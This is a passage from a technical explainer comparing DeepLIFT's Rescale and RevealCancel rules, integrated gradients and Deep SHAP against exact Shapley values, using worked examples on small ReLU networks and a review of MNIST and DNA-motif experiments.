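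In both examples the rule gets the total right, but this doesn't guarantee a correct division. The saturated network gives each feature its Shapley value at $(1,1)$ because the two features play identical parts there. Any rule that treats them alike and has the right total must give each of them 0.5. If the features change by different amounts, the results diverge:

| Function | Input | Rescale | Shapley values |
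|---|---|---|---|
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$ | $(1, 1)$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$ | $(1, 3)$ | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 + i_2 - 10)$ | $(8, 4)$ | 1.33 and 0.67 | 1 and 1 |

At $(1,3)$ either feature alone would saturate the network, so the larger size of $i_2$ doesn't change the output for any coalition. At $(8,4)$ neither feature alone reaches the threshold, but the two together do. The Shapley value splits the credit equally in both cases, while the Rescale rule splits it by size.

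### Inputs that oppose each other

The Rescale rule's errors are larger when inputs cancel each other. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(3,1)$, the pre-activation and the output both rise from 0 to 2. The multiplier is therefore 1, and the contributions are 3 and −1, whereas the Shapley values are 2.5 and −0.5. At $(1,3)$ the pre-activation falls to −2 and the output stays at 0, so the multiplier and both contributions are 0. The Shapley values are 0.5 and −0.5, because $x_1$ alone would raise the output to 1 and adding $x_2$ would return it to 0.

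In each case the rule uses only the activation function's values at the baseline and at the input. At $(3,1)$ those are $\mathrm{ReLU}(0) = 0$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(2) = 2$. A linear unit that output its pre-activation unchanged would have the same two values, so the rule gives the same attributions as for that unit. But the Shapley value also depends on the coalition in which only $x_2$ is on, where the pre-activation is −1 and the ReLU outputs 0.

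For positive inputs to this unit, the error in each feature's contribution is half the smaller of the two inputs. This error can be much larger than the output. For example, at $(100, 99)$ the output is 1, the Rescale contributions are 100 and −99, and the Shapley values are 50.5 and −49.5.

The contributions also jump between nearby inputs, from 2.01 and −2 at $(2.01, 2)$ to 0 and 0 at $(1.99, 2)$, while the Shapley values stay at about 1 and −1. The jump occurs because the baseline pre-activation lies exactly at the ReLU's kink, so the average slope, like the derivative, is 1 for every positive pre-activation and 0 for every negative one. Shrikumar and colleagues present continuity as an advantage of measuring differences from a baseline, which holds for the threshold unit with its single input but not here.

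If a ReLU network has no additive constants and the baseline is all zeros, every pre-activation in the network is zero at the baseline. Ancona and colleagues' results imply that the Rescale rule then gives the same attributions as gradient × input, including their jumps. Most trained networks have additive constants, and the saturation and threshold examples depend on them.

Shrikumar and colleagues use another small network to show the damage that cancellation can do. It computes the smaller of two numbers:

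$$\min(i_1, i_2) = i_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2)$$

Here $i_1$ reaches the output both directly and through the ReLU. At $(3,1)$ the ReLU's multiplier is 1, so $i_1$ contributes 3 to the ReLU and $i_2$ contributes −1. The output subtracts the ReLU, so $i_1$ gets $3 - 3 = 0$ and $i_2$ gets $0 - (-1) = 1$. At $(1,3)$ the ReLU's multiplier is 0, so $i_1$ gets 1 from its direct connection, $i_2$ gets 0, and the smaller input again gets all the credit.

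| Function | Input | Rescale | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2)$ | $(3, 1)$ | 3 and −1 | 2.5 and −0.5 |
| $\min(i_1, i_2)$ | $(3, 1)$ | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2)$ | $(1, 3)$ | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| $\min(i_1, i_2)$ | $(1, 3)$ | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The error in each contribution is 0.5 because the rest of the network is linear and passes on the ReLU's error directly. At $(3,1)$ this error is modest relative to the ReLU's contributions of 3 and −1, but in the minimum it determines whether an input appears to matter at all.

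Shrikumar and colleagues call the Rescale result misleading because it gives everything to the smaller input, even though returning either input to zero would remove the whole output. The smaller input does limit the output, and a slight increase in the larger one would change nothing. But this only describes small changes near the current input values, while the attribution is supposed to explain the rise from the baseline.

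### The link to integrated gradients

Integrated gradients also gives the smaller input all the credit. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) point out in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* that the two methods are the same at a single non-linear unit.

The proof is short. Let $y = g(b + \sum_i w_i x_i)$, and move along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The pre-activation is then $h_0 + \alpha\,\Delta h$, where $h_0$ is its baseline value and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. The slope of $y$ with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$ times the slope of $g$, so

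$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \Delta x_i \int_0^1 w_i\, g'(h_0 + \alpha\,\Delta h)\, d\alpha = w_i\,\Delta x_i\, \frac{g(h_0 + \Delta h) - g(h_0)}{\Delta h} = w_i\,\Delta x_i\,\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta h}.$$

The last expression is the Rescale contribution. The ratio $\Delta y/\Delta h$ is the average slope of the activation function between its baseline and actual pre-activations, and it is the same for every input of the unit. If $\Delta h = 0$, the slope is $g'(h_0)$ all along the line, and the integral gives $w_i\,\Delta x_i\,g'(h_0)$. DeepLIFT also uses the derivative in this case, so it agrees with integrated gradients if $g$ has no kink at $h_0$.

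At a single unit, the equality holds for steps of any size. In their July 2026 survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey say that the two methods coincide in the limit of small changes to the input. A network with several layers does need some restriction, because average slopes, unlike derivatives, generally don't obey the chain rule.

### Divisible features and whole features

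Economists knew the formula for integrated gradients long before researchers used it to explain neural networks. They call it the Aumann–Shapley value and use it to share costs among goods that come in continuous amounts. It extends the Shapley value to players that can be divided into arbitrarily small pieces.

To see the connection, cut each feature's change into $k$ equal slices and treat every slice as a separate player. Switch the slices on in random order, and credit each feature with the contributions of its own slices. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at $(3,1)$, this gives:

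| Slices per feature | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the ordinary Shapley value) | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 2.67 | −0.67 |
| 3 | 2.75 | −0.75 |
| Limit of infinitely many | 3 | −1 |

With two slices per feature, for example, there are six possible orders. In three of them, a slice of $x_1$ comes first, the ReLU's input never goes below zero, and $x_1$ gets 3. In two others, a slice of $x_2$ comes first and has no effect, a slice of $x_1$ comes second, and $x_1$ gets 2.5. In the last order, both slices of $x_2$ come first and $x_1$ gets 2. The average for $x_1$ is 2.67.

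When the slices are very fine, a random order almost always switches on the features at about the same rate, so after a quarter of the slices, roughly a quarter of each feature is on. The path stays close to the straight line from the baseline to the input, which is the path that integrated gradients uses. On that line $x_1$ is always three times $x_2$, so the pre-activation never becomes negative. When each feature is switched on whole, half of the orders pass through $(0,1)$, where the pre-activation is −1. The Rescale rule therefore omits the effect of this negative pre-activation, which the ordinary Shapley value includes.

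The difference also shows up in the algebra. Deng and colleagues' 2021 paper expands a function into products of powers of its features and asks how each method divides a product. Integrated gradients divides it according to the exponents, so for $x_1^2 x_2$ it gives two thirds to $x_1$ and one third to $x_2$. The Shapley value gives one half to each, because both features must be on for the product to differ from zero. This explains the two results for $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5,1)$, which expands to

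$$x_1^3 + 3x_1^2x_2 + 3x_1x_2^2 + x_2^3 = 125 + 75 + 15 + 1.$$

Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ all of the first term, 125, plus two thirds of 75 and one third of 15, for a total of 180. The Shapley value splits each mixed term equally between the inputs, so $x_1$ gets $125 + 37.5 + 7.5 = 170$. For a unit that cubed its pre-activation, the Rescale rule would also give $x_1$ 180, because $x_1$ supplies five sixths of the sum and five sixths of 216 is 180.

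By the same reasoning, the Rescale rule would be exact for a unit that squared its pre-activation, because the only mixed terms would be products like $x_1 x_2$, which the Rescale rule and Shapley values both split equally between the two inputs. The error therefore comes from interactions that the two methods divide differently, not from curvature or interaction alone.

Whether a feature is divisible depends on what it represents. A pixel can be half as bright, but a sentence can't contain half a word, even if the network can process the word's vector scaled by half. Chen and colleagues regard the Aumann–Shapley value as fundamentally different from the ordinary Shapley values they want to approximate. In their view, the Rescale rule's equality with the Aumann–Shapley value doesn't justify using the rule to estimate ordinary Shapley values.

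### When the rule is exact

Write $a_i = w_i\,\Delta x_i$ for the amount by which feature $i$ moves the pre-activation. With the features in coalition $S$ switched on, the pre-activation is

$$h_S = h_0 + \sum_{i \in S} a_i.$$

If only one feature changes, it receives all of $\Delta y$ under both methods, whatever the activation function. This is why the attribution in the threshold example is correct.

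If several features change, the Rescale rule is exact when a single straight line, $g(h_S) = c + m\,h_S$, fits the activation function at the pre-activations $h_S$ of all coalitions $S$. Switching on feature $i$ then always adds $m\,a_i$ to the output, so $m\,a_i$ is its Shapley value. The baseline and the actual input also lie on this line, so $\Delta y/\Delta h = m$ and the Rescale rule gives the same value. If the changes cancel so that $\Delta h = 0$, the rule uses the derivative at the baseline instead, which must also equal $m$.

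For a ReLU, this means that all the pre-activations must lie on the same side of the kink. Checking it doesn't require $2^n$ evaluations, because the lowest pre-activation comes from switching on only the features with negative $a_i$, and the highest from switching on only those with positive $a_i$. The rule is exact if

$$h_0 + \sum_{a_i < 0} a_i \ge 0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad h_0 + \sum_{a_i > 0} a_i \le 0,$$

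apart from the undefined slope when a cancellation leaves the unit exactly at its kink. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at $(3,1)$, the lowest value is −1 and the highest is 3, so neither condition holds. Adding a constant of 5 inside the ReLU raises them to 4 and 8. The unit then behaves linearly for every coalition, and the contributions of 3 and −1 are exactly right.

If the baseline pre-activation is zero, the rule is exact whenever all inputs change the pre-activation in the same direction. If the baseline pre-activation is not zero, such inputs can still move it across the kink, as in the saturated network at $(1,3)$.

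The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The saturated network at $(1,1)$ violates it, but the rule still gives the right answer there by symmetry. More generally, the rule is exact when every feature that changes the pre-activation changes it by the same amount. Sigmoid and tanh units are curved almost everywhere, so they usually meet the condition only approximately, for instance when all the pre-activations stay within a short stretch of the curve.

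### A claim that ReLU networks are exact

Sarpong and Commey make a much stronger claim. Their survey describes Deep SHAP as an extension of the Rescale rule and says that, given a single fixed baseline, its approximation is "exact for linear models and for the composition of linear and ReLU ...". They call it a heuristic only for more complex architectures.

Taken literally, the claim is false. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ is a linear layer followed by a ReLU layer. With $(0,0)$ as the single fixed baseline, the Rescale rule gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ attributions of 3 and −1 at $(3,1)$, while their Shapley values, as the survey defines them, are 2.5 and −0.5.

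Other readings of the survey's claim of exactness are more defensible. The attributions sum to the exact total, but this is only the efficiency property. The Rescale rule gives the exact Aumann–Shapley value at a single unit, but the survey's claim covers compositions of layers and concerns the ordinary Shapley value. The claim would also be true if no coalition moved any ReLU across its kink, but the survey doesn't state this condition. The claim is probably a slip, since the survey's summary table has the word "approximation" in the row for Deep SHAP.

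A voting example shows how far the claim is from being true. Suppose that three parties have two votes each, a fourth has one, and a motion needs four votes. Let each $x_i$ rise from 0 to 1 when party $i$ votes in favour, and let $h = 2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4$ count the votes. Two ReLUs are enough to compute the outcome:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(h - 3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(h - 4)$$

For whole numbers of votes, this is 1 if the motion passes and 0 if it fails. The fourth party never changes the result, because the other three together always cast an even number of votes, and one more vote can't raise the total from two to four. The fourth party is therefore a null player with a Shapley value of zero, and each of the large parties has a Shapley value of one third.

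When all four vote in favour, $h$ rises from 0 to 7. The first ReLU rises from 0 to 4 and the second from 0 to 3, so their multipliers are $\tfrac47$ and $\tfrac37$. The difference is $\tfrac17$, so the Rescale rule divides the power in proportion to the votes, giving the parties $\tfrac27$, $\tfrac27$, $\tfrac27$ and $\tfrac17$. The fourth party gets credit because the network's output changes with $x_4$ when $h$ lies between 3 and 4, though no coalition produces such a value.

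No similar shortcut is likely to work for all ReLU networks, because it would also solve a hard problem about voting games. Deciding whether a voter is a null player is coNP-complete, so a fast general method for it would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The two-ReLU construction works for any game with whole-number votes, and a voter's Shapley value in such a game is zero only if the voter is a null player. A single backward pass that gave exact Shapley values for every composition of linear and ReLU layers would therefore identify null players quickly. Marzouk and colleagues used voting games in their intractability proofs for sigmoid networks and for recurrent networks with ReLUs.

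## How does the RevealCancel rule come closer to Shapley values?

The RevealCancel rule sorts the inputs of a non-linear unit into those that raise its pre-activation and those that lower it, and gives each group its exact Shapley value. Within a group, it divides the credit in proportion to the size of each input's contribution, as the Rescale rule does. This removes the error that arises when two inputs cancel each other. The rule doesn't help when all inputs move the pre-activation in the same direction, and for a unit with many small inputs, its results can be further from the Shapley values than those of the Rescale rule.

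### Two players at each unit

Let $\Delta h^+$ be the sum of all positive contributions $w_i\,\Delta x_i$ to the pre-activation, and $\Delta h^-$ the sum of all negative ones. Shrikumar and colleagues divide the change in the unit's output into two parts:

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\bigl[g(h_0 + \Delta h^+) - g(h_0)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[g(h_0 + \Delta h^- + \Delta h^+) - g(h_0 + \Delta h^-)\bigr]$$

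$$\Delta y^- = \tfrac12\bigl[g(h_0 + \Delta h^-) - g(h_0)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[g(h_0 + \Delta h^+ + \Delta h^-) - g(h_0 + \Delta h^+)\bigr]$$

These are the Shapley values of a two-player game in which one player switches on all the inputs that push $h$ up and the other switches on all those that push it down. In the formula for $\Delta y^+$, the first bracket is what the upward player adds when it moves first, and the second is what it adds when it moves last. These are the only possible orders, so the average of the two brackets is the Shapley value. When we add the two formulas, the terms with only one group switched on cancel, which leaves $g(h_0 + \Delta h) - g(h_0) = \Delta y$, so summation-to-delta still holds.

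RevealCancel needs two values of the activation function that the Rescale rule doesn't use, one with only the upward inputs on and one with only the downward inputs on. Each group then gets its own multiplier:

$$m^+ = \frac{\Delta y^+}{\Delta h^+}, \qquad m^- = \frac{\Delta y^-}{\Delta h^-}$$

An input's contribution to the output is $w_i\,\Delta x_i$ times the multiplier of its group. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) describes an R package that includes the RevealCancel rule.

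For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at $(3,1)$, each group has one member, with $\Delta h^+ = 3$ and $\Delta h^- = -1$. The formulas give

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12(3 - 0) + \tfrac12(2 - 0) = 2.5, \qquad \Delta y^- = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(2 - 3) = -0.5,$$

which are the Shapley values. The rule is exact for any activation function if at most one input pushes up and at most one pushes down, because the two groups are then the inputs themselves. For $\tanh(x_1 - x_2)$ at $(2,2)$ it gives 0.96 and −0.96, where the Rescale rule gives 2 and −2.

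The RevealCancel rule also corrects the attributions for a network that computes $\min(i_1, i_2)$ as $i_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2)$. At $(3,1)$, $i_1$ gets $3 - 2.5 = 0.5$ and $i_2$ gets $0 - (-0.5) = 0.5$. In general, each input gets half of the minimum.

The cancellation happens in the weighted sum, before the activation function. Sarpong and Commey connect RevealCancel's advantage with non-monotone activation functions, but ReLU and tanh are both monotone.

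In a deeper network, DeepLIFT keeps the positive and negative parts of each unit's change separate because they can have different multipliers. A unit in the next layer groups its inputs by the sign of their net contributions, so both parts of an input normally go into the same group. The tanh unit above has no net change, so its net contribution has no sign. In such cases, DeepLIFT assigns half of each part to each group so that credit can still reach $x_1$ and $x_2$.

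### From one group to one group per input

Both rules are k-partition approximations, a family that Chen and colleagues defined in 2021. Such an approximation splits a unit's inputs into $K$ groups that don't overlap, computes each group's exact Shapley value, and divides that value among the group's members in proportion to their contributions. The Rescale rule uses one group, while RevealCancel uses two, one for positive contributions and one for negative. If every input has its own group, there is nothing to divide, and the results are the unit's Shapley values.

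The number of activation function values needed grows exponentially with the number of groups, because $K$ groups have $2^K$ coalitions. The Rescale rule needs two values and RevealCancel needs four. For a unit with 100 inputs, using one group per input would require $2^{100}$ values.

Three inputs are enough to show what grouping leaves out, as in $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3)$ with a baseline of zero and an input of $(2, 1, 2)$. The upward group, $x_1$ and $x_2$, contributes 3 to the pre-activation, and the downward group, $x_3$, contributes −2. The output is 3 with only the upward group on, 0 with only the downward group on, and 1 with both, so $\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12(3 + 1) = 2$ and $\Delta y^- = \tfrac12(0 - 2) = -1$. The upward multiplier is $\tfrac23$, so $x_1$ gets $\tfrac43$ and $x_2$ gets $\tfrac23$.

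| Method | Groups | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| RevealCancel | 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 | −1 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 4/3 | 5/6 | −7/6 |

The absolute errors add up to $\tfrac53$ for Rescale and $\tfrac13$ for RevealCancel. RevealCancel's remaining error comes from leaving out the orders in which $x_3$ is switched on between the other two inputs. It averages only the effect of switching on $x_3$ before both of them, which is 0, and after both of them, which is −2, to get −1. In two of the six possible orders, $x_3$ comes second and lowers the output by 2 if it follows $x_1$ and by 1 if it follows $x_2$. Averaging over all six orders gives the Shapley value, $-\tfrac76$.

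If all inputs push in the same direction, one group is empty and RevealCancel gives the same results as Rescale. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at $(2,1)$, the pre-activation rises from −2 to 1 and the output from 0 to 1. Both rules divide the output in proportion to the size of the inputs, which gives $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac13$. Neither input can raise the output alone, so the Shapley values are one half each. The inputs also push in the same direction in the saturated network at $(1,3)$ and in the voting example, so RevealCancel doesn't correct the Rescale rule's errors there either.

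### Splitting at the mean

In 2019, Chen and colleagues proposed a variant that also splits the inputs into two groups, but at the mean contribution instead of at zero. They expected this to separate the inputs better with about the same amount of computation.

The variant gives exact Shapley values for any unit with two inputs. If the two contributions differ, their mean lies between them, so each input gets its own group. If they are equal, both inputs are in the same group and share the credit equally, as symmetry requires. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at $(2,1)$, the mean is 1.5, and the variant gives one half to each input.

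The variant even gives the exact Shapley values for the voting example. The mean contribution is 1.75 votes, so the party with one vote is in a group of its own. That party gets 0.5 from the ReLU that the network adds and −0.5 from the ReLU that it subtracts, for a total of zero. The large parties get one third each. Like any fast method, the variant can't give exact values for every voting game unless P = NP.

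Chen and colleagues tested the idea on a single function, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + 100)$. With all baselines at zero, they drew 100 inputs whose features ranged from −1,000 to 1,000, computed the exact Shapley values, and measured each rule's mean absolute error. The mean split was much more accurate than the Rescale rule and modestly more accurate than the original RevealCancel. A calculation for one such input, $(900, 300, 100, -500)$, gives a similar picture:

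| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 900 | 300 | 100 | −500 | 66.7 |
| RevealCancel, split at zero | 761.5 | 253.8 | 84.6 | −300 | 35.9 |
| RevealCancel, split at the mean | 787.5 | 262.5 | 62.5 | −312.5 | 33.3 |
| Shapley values | 833.3 | 250 | 83.3 | −366.7 | 0 |

Here the mean is 200, so $x_3$ moves to the group of $x_4$. This makes the result for $x_3$ worse, but the results for $x_1$ and $x_4$ improve by more.

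The test is weak evidence for using RevealCancel on real networks because it covers only one unit with four equally weighted inputs and no trained network. Chen and colleagues mainly used the Rescale rule in the rest of the paper, and they ask for more empirical work on RevealCancel.

Splitting at the mean can also make an input's credit jump when another input changes slightly, which splitting at zero avoids. In $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3)$ with $x_1 = 10$ and $x_3 = 2$, raising $x_2$ from 3.9 to 4.1 moves its contribution past the mean, so $x_2$ changes groups. The credit given to $x_3$ then jumps from −2 to −1, although its Shapley value stays at $-\tfrac43$. With a split at zero, an input changes groups only when its contribution is zero, so the change transfers no credit between groups. Splitting at the mean can also produce a group whose positive and negative contributions add up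 to zero, which leaves its multiplier undefined.

### Units with many inputs

The examples so far have had at most four inputs, but a unit in a trained network can have hundreds. Suppose that $k$ inputs contribute $3/k$ each to a ReLU's pre-activation and $k$ others contribute $-1/k$ each. With a baseline of zero, the output is 2 for every $k$. Inputs within a group are alike, so we only need to find the positive group's total credit. The calculation is the same as for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at $(3,1)$ with each feature cut into slices, except that the slices are now separate inputs.

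| Inputs per group | Shapley values | RevealCancel | Rescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.79 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Limit of infinitely many | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |

With one or two inputs per group, RevealCancel is closer to the Shapley values than the Rescale rule is. With three, the two rules are equally far off, and with four, the Rescale rule is closer. As the number of inputs per group grows, the Rescale rule's attributions converge to the Shapley values.

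RevealCancel gives too much weight to the extreme case in which all the downward inputs come before all the upward ones. It gives this case a weight of one half, which is correct when each group has one input. With four per group, only one in 70 random orders begins with all four downward inputs. A typical order mixes the two kinds, so the pre-activation rarely falls far below zero and the ReLU seldom cuts anything off.

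RevealCancel should therefore work best at units where one or two large inputs oppose each other. At a unit that sums hundreds of small contributions, the Rescale rule may well be closer to the Shapley values. We can't tell from a test with four inputs which situation is more common in trained networks.

### How each rule divides an interaction

Deng and colleagues (2021) reach a more favourable conclusion about RevealCancel. They apply their Taylor expansion, which writes a function as a sum of products of powers, to one layer at a time. Rescale divides a term with several inputs according to their exponents, as integrated gradients does, while the Shapley value divides it equally among them. RevealCancel also uses the exponents when all the inputs in a term belong to one group. If a term contains inputs from both groups, each group gets half, which is then divided within the group according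 to the exponents.

Deng and colleagues illustrate this with four terms, where $x_1$ and $x_3$ contribute positively and $x_2$ contributes negatively. The table gives the share each method assigns to $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and the last row adds a simpler term.

| Term | Rescale | RevealCancel | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2^2$ | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| $x_1^3x_2$ | 3/4, 1/4, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
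| $x_1x_3^3$ | 1/4, 0, 3/4 | 1/4, 0, 3/4 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| $x_1x_2x_3^2$ | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

(The printed example also gives $x_3$ a share of the first two terms, which don't contain it. This must be a slip, because it contradicts the paper's own theorem.)

Deng and colleagues conclude that RevealCancel's division is closer to that of the Shapley value than the Rescale rule's is. This is true for a term with one input from each group, which RevealCancel divides exactly as the Shapley value does, but not in general. For $x_1x_2x_3^2$, the two rules have the same total error. For $x_1x_2x_3$, the Rescale rule is exact and RevealCancel isn't, because it gives $x_2$ half of the term for being alone in its group. The same problem occurs in wide units, because RevealCancel divides the credit between two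 groups without regard to how many inputs each contains.

The analysis doesn't apply directly to ReLU, which has no derivative at zero. Deng and colleagues use softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, to draw conclusions about ReLU networks. They do the same in their 2023 successor paper.

They also don't think equal division is always better. They think that if the inputs are business partners' investments and the output is the profit, a larger investment deserves a larger share, as under integrated gradients or Rescale. For neighbouring pixels in an image, they prefer the Shapley value, because a brighter pixel doesn't necessarily matter more to recognition.

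### Erasing pixels from digits

Shrikumar and colleagues tested RevealCancel in 2017 on one image task and one DNA task. They didn't compute exact Shapley values for either, so the experiments show how useful the scores were for those tasks, but give only indirect evidence of how accurate they were.

For the image task, they trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer before its output, and it classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. The task was to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels, for example an 8 into a 3 or a 6. For each pixel, they subtracted its score for the target digit from its score for the original digit. They then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image). They measured how far this shifted the network's log-odds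 from the original digit towards the target, using 1,000 images of the original digit.

DeepLIFT with RevealCancel produced larger shifts than gradient × input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals at ReLUs during the backward pass. Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse. Computing integrated gradients with ten steps instead of five made little difference, so a coarse integral probably didn't cause the method's lower score.

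Erasing a pixel sets it to its baseline value of zero, so the test fits DeepLIFT's definition of absence. But methods do well on the test if their scores predict the effect of erasing many pixels together from a complete image. A Shapley value averages over coalitions of all sizes, including those where most of the image is already missing. A method could therefore do well on this test without its scores being close to the Shapley values.

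### Finding motifs in DNA

For the second task, Shrikumar and colleagues used the simulated DNA sequences on which gradient × input had shown its threshold problem. Each sequence had 200 random letters and could contain up to three inserted motifs for each of two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter contained both kinds of motif, a quarter only GATA1's, a quarter only TAL1's and a quarter neither. One network, with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer, learned to predict whether a sequence contained both kinds of motif, whether it contained GATA1's, and whether it contained TAL1's.

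Because the researchers had inserted the motifs, they knew which parts of a sequence should matter. A TAL1 motif should score highly for the TAL1 question and the question about both, but not for the GATA1 question. For the question about both, a motif should also score higher when the other one is present. The researchers scored each motif's five best matches in every sequence.

When the task was to detect both GATA1 and TAL1, gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale on every layer gave some strong TAL1 matches a total score of zero or less, even in sequences that contained both motifs. Using RevealCancel on the fully connected layer fixed this. Guided backpropagation multiplied by the input didn't miss any strong matches either, but it wrongly gave TAL1 credit when the task was to detect GATA1 alone.

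The minimum network may explain why Rescale failed here. A network that checks for two motifs has to compute something like the smaller of two signals, and Rescale can assign all the credit for a minimum to one of them. Two groups should also be a good approximation in a fully connected layer that combines a few strong motif signals.

RevealCancel didn't always work best. Using it on every layer gave noisier scores than using Rescale on the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only on the fully connected one. In one example sequence, the letters CAGTTG resembled the TAL1 motif CAGATG by chance, and the combination of rules showed the two real motifs more clearly. On the digits, though, any use of Rescale had made the results worse.

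### Why exactness and noise suppression can conflict

Shrikumar and colleagues attribute the noise to convolutional units that stay inactive. If such a unit detects a motif, an input too weak to activate it may resemble the motif only by chance, so its letters should get no credit. The Rescale rule gives them none whenever the unit's pre-activation changes but its output doesn't, because the multiplier is then zero. RevealCancel can still give them credit because it also considers the upward inputs without the downward ones, and the upward inputs alone might have activated the unit.

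For a detector $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 2)$ with a baseline of zero and an input of $(4, 3)$, the pre-activation rises from −2 to −1. The output stays at zero, so the Rescale rule gives both inputs zero. But changing $x_1$ alone would raise both the pre-activation and the output to 2. RevealCancel therefore gives 1 to $x_1$ and −1 to $x_2$, which are the exact Shapley values. These scores are nonzero because Shapley values include the coalition in which $x_1$ is on and $x_2$ is off. If an output of zero means that no motif is present, however, the scores look like noise, because they cancel each other and belong to letters that made no difference to the output. In that case, Rescale gives the cleaner picture at this unit, although it is less exact.

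With more inputs, the conflict can shrink or disappear. If the upward contribution of 4 is split equally among four inputs, and the downward contribution of −3 equally among four others, RevealCancel still gives the upward group a total of 1 and Rescale still gives it 0. The group's Shapley values now sum to only about 0.26, so Rescale is both cleaner and more accurate here.

The convolutional units in the DNA network probably resembled this second detector more than the first. The network had four input channels per position, one for each letter, and all four differed from the baseline of expected letter frequencies. A unit that read ten positions would have had 40 changing inputs. Some of the noise that RevealCancel produced on these layers may therefore have been approximation error rather than the letters' actual effects in other coalitions. Comparing the scores with exact Shapley values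 for individual units would have distinguished the two explanations.

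## What does Deep SHAP add to DeepLIFT?

Deep SHAP keeps DeepLIFT's chain rule but derives each network component's multipliers from that component's Shapley values. For weighted sums and for activation functions with a single input, this gives the same results as DeepLIFT's Linear and Rescale rules. Deep SHAP as originally defined differs from DeepLIFT mainly at units that output the largest of their inputs. A later extension applies the same chaining to series of models that combine neural networks, decision trees and linear models.

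### How the link arose

The first DeepLIFT paper, from 2016, contained only the Linear and Rescale rules. Later that year, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016) described DeepLIFT's contributions as the Shapley values of a linearised version of the network.

Replacing each activation function with the straight line through its baseline and actual states makes the network linear. The Shapley values of this linear network are sums over its paths, and they equal DeepLIFT's contributions under the Rescale rule. But almost any attribution method gives the Shapley values of some linear function. If a method assigns $a_i$ to feature $i$, and nothing to features that are unchanged from the baseline, then a linear function with slopes $a_i/\Delta x_i$ has those amounts as its Shapley values. So the connection is only informative if there is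 a reason to choose one linearisation over another.

Lundberg and Lee called DeepLIFT's rules for linearising a network's components "intuitive, but arbitrary". They proposed calculating the Shapley values of each type of component and using those to linearise it. Their example was the maximum function, for which this method gives a different answer from DeepLIFT's.

Shrikumar and colleagues credited the note in their 2017 paper and introduced RevealCancel as a better approximation of the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee then defined Deep SHAP in a 2017 paper and cited RevealCancel as evidence that the Shapley connection was useful. Their only test on a neural network left out Deep SHAP and compared the old and new versions of DeepLIFT with Kernel SHAP, a slower method that estimates Shapley values by running the model on many coalitions.

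### The definition, step by step

Lundberg and Lee define Deep SHAP on a small network with one hidden layer. The features are $x_i$, the hidden units are $y_j$, the output is $z$, and $\Delta$ is a change from the baseline, which they define as the average input. The method has four steps.

1. Treat the output component as a game whose players are the hidden units. Find each unit's Shapley value $\phi_{y_j}(z)$ and divide it by the unit's change: $m_{y_j z} = \phi_{y_j}(z) / \Delta y_j$.
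2. Do the same for each hidden unit, with the features as players: $m_{x_i y_j} = \phi_{x_i}(y_j) / \Delta x_i$.
3. Combine the multipliers with DeepLIFT's chain rule: $m_{x_i z} = \sum_j m_{x_i y_j}\, m_{y_j z}$.
4. Multiply by the feature's change: $\phi_{x_i}(z) \approx m_{x_i z}\,\Delta x_i$.

The first two steps can be exact. The approximation enters with the chain rule, which assumes proportional inheritance.

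For example, take

$$y_1 = 2x_1 + x_2, \qquad y_2 = 4x_2, \qquad z = \max(y_1, y_2),$$

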